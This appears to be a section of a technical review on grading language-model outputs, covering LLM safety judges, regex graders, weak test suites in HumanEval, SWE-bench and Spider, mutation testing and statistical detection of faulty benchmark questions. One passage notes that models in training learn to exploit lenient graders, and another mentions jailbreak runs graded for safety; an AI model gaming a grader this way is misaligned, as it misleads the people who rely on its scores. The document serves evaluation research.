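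Explicit instructions don't always correct a judge. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges new context or a different definition of safety. The judges could use new information, but they rarely changed a verdict when the context or definition conflicted with their existing view. Judges also disagree with one another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that judges may favor replies from related models, which is a conflict of interest when a developer uses its own model to test its safety training.

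A single agreement figure can hide these problems. If 1% of replies are harmful, a judge that labels everything safe agrees with people 99% of the time, but its kappa is zero. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports a milder case, in which raw agreement between two judges was high but kappa was lower where harmful replies were very rare. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) uses a more informative test, reporting missed harm and false alarms separately for replies in different styles.

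Souly and colleagues also point out that results from a hosted judge may not be reproducible if the provider changes the model. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* records the exact version of the StrongREJECT code it used. This keeps the rubric and formula constant, but a hosted model that applies them could still change. An evaluator can avoid this by saving a copy of a judge with public weights and running that copy.

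The cost of a model judge matters less than it used to. Yu and colleagues paid $5.15 for 800 verdicts from GPT-4, compared with $0.02 for their smallest extractor. In the same year, Souly and colleagues could run a dozen jailbreaks on 313 prompts and grade the replies with GPT-4o-mini for less than a dollar, or under 0.03 cents per reply. The cost can still be significant in training, where a grader may mark millions of replies.

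### When exact matching is the better choice

Exact matching is the better choice when a correct answer has only one acceptable form and the model reliably uses it. When the format was required, Molfese and colleagues' regex matched human judgments almost as well as xFinder did (97.9 vs. 98.4). Using a model would have improved agreement by half a point while adding cost and a new source of error. Exact matching also works well for whole-number answers, as long as the rule can find them. On AIME 2025, the regex grader and the small trained judge were less than a point apart.

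String matching is also better when small differences matter. One wrong digit makes a phone number or product code useless, and a judge that looks for similar meaning may overlook it. Strict rules can be safer in training, where models learn to exploit a lenient grader.

Evaluators can sometimes make string matching work by telling the model how to phrase its refusals. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) prompted models to decline off-topic requests with the sentence "I cannot answer that." The grader checked the start of each reply for a few words such as "cannot" and "unable," and its verdicts matched human judgment on a sample of 90 prompts. The same list would miss many refusals from a model that had not been given a sentence to use.

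## Test suites whose inputs are too alike

Developers can check a grader by running it on sample replies whose correct verdicts they already know, but a faulty grader can pass this check if the samples are too similar. One regex grader was right on 94.4% of replies to GSM8K and 73.3% of replies to MATH, so someone who tested it only on GSM8K's whole-number answers would have thought it much better than it was.

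The similarity between samples is usually unintentional. A tester who makes up arithmetic answers tends to write numbers like 7, 18 and 250 rather than −0.5 or 1,080. Someone who works in English writes test sentences in plain English letters. A script that fills in the template "The answer is N." a hundred times produces samples that differ only in the number.

### What 100 passes prove

A grader might take the last run of digits in a reply and compare it with the gold answer. If its author tests it on 100 correct replies such as "The answer is 18.", all with whole numbers from 1 to 999, it will grade all of them correctly.

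If the grader failed on a share q of such replies, the chance of 100 passes in a row would be

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰.

This chance drops to 5% when q is 2.95%, so the author can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. But that bound holds only for replies like the ones in the test.

Suppose 10% of the answers in real use are decimals. In "The answer is 12.5", the last run of digits is "5", so the grader rejects a correct reply. If it fails on every decimal and grades everything else correctly, its true failure rate on correct replies is 10%, more than three times the bound. Testing 10,000 whole numbers instead of 100 would lower the bound to 0.03%, but the true rate would still be 10%. A random sample of 29 real answers would have a 95% chance of including a decimal.

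### HumanEval and EvalPlus

Code benchmarks usually run the model's program on test inputs and check what it returns, rather than comparing program text, but those inputs can be too alike. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks from OpenAI, averages fewer than ten tests per task.

One task is to return the numbers that two lists have in common, in increasing order. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted the numbers correctly and then converted them to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, report that this program passed all the original tests. In the tests they show, the shared numbers are 2, 3 and 4. Python arranges small whole numbers in a small set by their remainder after division by eight, so these numbers happen to come out in order. If both lists are [6, 8, 1], the 8 has a remainder of 0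 and comes first, and the program returns 8, 1, 6.

Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus to write more varied tests. It shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing tests and asks for difficult inputs, about 30 per task. It then makes small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more. It runs the program being tested and the reference solution on the same inputs and compares the results. For 83 tasks, the team also specified the valid inputs, so that a program wouldn't fail for mishandling an invalid one.

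The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per task. Nearly all of the 26 models' scores fell. The table shows four of them, in percent, based on one fixed answer per task.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |

The two CodeLlama models overtook ChatGPT, which the study presents as a corrected ranking. But WizardCoder led ChatGPT by only two tasks. With randomly sampled answers, Phind was ahead of ChatGPT and WizardCoder was behind it on both versions of the benchmark. The drop in scores is much stronger evidence than the change in order.

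The variety of the tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues also selected small sets of tests from the full collection. When they chose tests only to run every branch of the code that the full collection ran, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%. Such tests can miss bugs, because running a faulty line reveals the fault only if the input makes the result wrong. When they also chose tests that caught deliberately inserted bugs and wrong programs by other models, GPT-4 scored 78.0% with an average of only 16 tests per task.

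The team also found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions. One date-checking function rejected December 31, 1999, because of missing brackets. A new test based on that function would have failed every correct program, so the team had to repair the reference solutions before using them to grade.

These scores are now out of date, but researchers kept using the benchmark. *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025) tested its methods on both versions and treated a large drop in score between them as a sign of fragile code.

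### SWE-bench: weak tests and misread logs

SWE-bench uses larger tasks, taken from real problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent edits the project's code, and its edit (a patch) succeeds if it passes the tests for that problem and breaks no existing ones. The project's developers wrote the problem's tests to check their own fix, so they may miss mistakes in a different fix.

In one task, a curve-fitting function has to handle missing data in two lists, x and y. The developers' test has missing values in both. A patch from an IBM agent removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the test but fails when only x has missing values.

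In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found this fault by having GPT-4o write extra tests and comparing the results for the agents' patches with those for the developers' own. Two of the researchers then reviewed the differences. They found weak tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, even though 93 professional developers had helped screen the tasks in Verified. On those 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong.

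The study also found a string-matching fault in SWE-bench, which uses regular expressions to identify passing tests in the test log. When a log entry covered two lines, the parser could mistake a comment such as "Regression for #9362" for the test's name. Such errors affected the stored test lists for about 54% of the tasks, but correcting them exposed only 79 wrong patches in Verified and 64 in Lite.

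Together, the new tests and the corrected parser exposed 345 wrong patches. Amazon's agent, which led SWE-bench Verified, fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the agent in second place.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write plausible but wrong patches, and then to write tests that reject them. It ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), while UTBoost's tests rejected 105. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

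Some of these rejections are debatable. In one task, the original tests used only strings as passwords, so they passed 25 patches that would fail on a numeric password. The issue, as the paper summarizes it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. The researchers also found that their new tests for 53 tasks required details of the developers' fix, and they corrected those tests before calculating the final figures. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches.

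In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test required a function called get_annotation, but the task never mentioned that name, so a correct patch that used another name would fail. OpenAI also found that leading models could recall some of the original fixes from their training data.

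OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but Pro's tests may be just as weak. SWE-ABS lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on 150 tasks from Pro, compared with 14.6 on Verified. The comparison is slightly unfair to Pro, because the sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed.

Adding tests can remove false positives but introduce false negatives. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, recommend reporting both how many faults a stronger test suite finds and how many valid patches it still accepts. They also warn that if the same model writes the patch and the test, both may rest on the same misreading of the task.

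### Database queries that agree by chance

In another kind of benchmark, a model has to turn a question into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The grader runs the model's query and the gold query on a database and compares the results. Suppose the question is to find everyone called Alice who is at least 34. If the database contains no younger Alice, a query with no age condition returns the same people and passes.

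Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, tackled this problem on the Spider benchmark. For each gold query, they made an average of 94 near-copies, each with one detail changed, such as "at least 34" to "over 34". They then generated 1,000 random databases for each database layout. These included values from the gold query, such as 34 and "Alice", and close variants, such as 35. They kept a database only if the gold query and a near-copy gave different results on it after giving the same results on every database already kept.

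This process left an average of 42 databases per query. Zhong and colleagues used them to re-grade 21 systems submitted to Spider. Checking results on the single original database had made scores 6.5 points too high on average, and 11.0 on the hardest questions. The systems' ranking hardly changed overall, but it changed more on the hardest questions.

Spider's official grader compared the parts of each query with those of the reference query instead of comparing their results, so it rejected some correct queries that were written differently. Zhong and colleagues checked 100 queries that the official grader rejected but that passed on their test databases, and all 100 were correct.

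According to *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026), Spider remains a standard benchmark alongside newer ones such as BIRD, which has larger databases. BIRD's official scoring still runs the predicted and reference queries on one database, as *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes. It also converts the results to unordered sets, so a query can pass with its rows in the wrong order, even if the question asks for a ranking.

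*SpotIt* (2025) replaces test databases with formal verification, which checks mathematically whether two queries can ever give different results. It found wrong queries that ordinary testing had missed, but many of the differences came from faulty gold queries or ambiguous questions. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) also found widespread errors in parts of BIRD and Spider 2.0. More varied databases can't correct a score if the gold query is wrong.

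### Better tests for the small grader

The same methods work on the small grader that takes the last run of digits. The simplest is to change the form of a correct answer without changing its meaning, as Xin did with mathematical graders, and check that the verdict stays the same. The opposite method is to change the meaning while barely changing the form, as in the near-copies of the SQL queries, and check that the grader rejects the result. The first two rows of the table use the first method, and the other two use the second.

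| Gold answer | Answer in the reply | What the grader extracts | Grader's verdict | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18.00 | 00 | wrong | correct |
| 1080 | 1,080 | 080 | wrong | correct |
| 5 | −5 | 5 | correct | wrong |
| 5 | 12.5 | 5 | correct | wrong |

The original 100 cases could not have exposed the errors in the last two rows, because they contained no wrong answers.

Randomly generated inputs can cover combinations that the tester didn't think of. A short program can pick a number with a random sign, size and number of decimals, write it in a random format and put it into one of several sentences, some of which should contain other numbers. In half of the cases, the number differs from the gold answer. Nobody has to mark these replies by hand, because the program's choices determine the right verdict.

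Random inputs rarely test a narrow boundary. Suppose a grader accepts answers within 0.01 of the gold answer. Two random numbers between 0 and 1,000 will be that close only about once in 50,000 tries, so the tester has to add such pairs deliberately. Zhong and colleagues had a similar problem with two queries, one for dogs younger than average and one for dogs of average age or younger. The queries give different results only if a dog is exactly the average age, and none of the random databases contained such a dog.

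An author can check whether the tests are good enough by running them on deliberately broken graders. Suppose the author repairs the small grader so that it takes the last complete number, including any minus sign, commas and decimals, and compares it numerically with the gold answer. The author then makes five copies of the repaired grader, each with one fault, and runs the tests on them.

| Fault in the copy | A case that exposes it |
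|---|---|
| Ignores minus signs | Gold answer 5, reply "−5" |
| Drops everything after the decimal point | Gold answer 12.5, reply "12.5" |
| Can't read numbers with commas | Gold answer 1080, reply "1,080" |
| Takes the first number, not the last | Gold answer 18, reply "9 eggs at $2 each make $18" |
| Accepts every reply | Gold answer 18, reply "17" |

All five broken copies, including the one that accepts everything, pass the original 100 cases. The five cases in the table catch all five copies.

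This method, which programmers call mutation testing, also accounted for much of the improvement in SWE-ABS. The first set of new tests exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks. Adding tests for code that had not yet run raised the number to 198, and adding tests aimed at deliberately broken patches raised it to 251.

All these methods cover only the changes that the tester thinks of. The canonicalizer in *Baszta*, for example, did well against alterations that its own developers had made. A test suite should therefore also include real replies from a range of models, graded by people.

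### Finding faulty questions from the scores

Checking every question and reply in a large benchmark by hand would take too long. Truong, Tu and colleagues at Stanford University use statistics to decide which questions people should check first (*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, 2025).

They start from the common assumption that a model's average score is an adequate summary of its ability. Under that assumption, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

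P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. Better models have a higher chance on every question, so models that get one question right should also tend to do well on the others. The method calculates how strongly the results on each question correlate with the results on the rest. A low or negative correlation suggests a fault.

The Stanford HAI article *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) gives the example of a question with the gold answer "$5", where the grader rejected "$5.00" and "5 dollars". Suppose the stronger models write "$5.00" and the weaker ones write "$5". The weaker models then pass a question that the stronger ones fail, so it correlates negatively with the other questions and the method flags it. The paper itself describes a similar question from GSM8K, where the grader accepted "$7" but not "$7.00".

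Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. Reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. Stanford HAI's article mistakenly describes this best result as the precision across all nine benchmarks.

The precision should also be compared with how common faults are. People found faults in about 30% of the first 100 GSM8K questions, nearly all of them grading errors, so picking from those questions at random would give a precision of about 30%. A language model that reviewed the same 100 questions had a precision of 98%, but precision doesn't measure how many faults it missed.

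A flagged question isn't always faulty, because it may test a different skill from the rest of the benchmark. But when scores are close, correcting even a few faulty questions can change the rankings. About 5% of the questions in an earlier revision of GSM8K were invalid, and correcting the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest.

The method can't find an error that affects every model in the same way. If all the models write "$5.00" and fail, every score for that question is zero. Scores that never vary can't correlate with anything, so the question looks very hard. The decimal questions in DROP, which no model could get right, would have looked like this. The same problem arises if a faulty grader accepts every reply to a question.

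Less extreme errors can also stay hidden if the models are too alike. Truong and colleagues note that many language models share similar training data and designs. On GSM8K, their method became more precise as they added models and developers, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. Evaluators should also read some replies to any question that every model fails or every model passes, because correlations can't be used to find errors in those questions.
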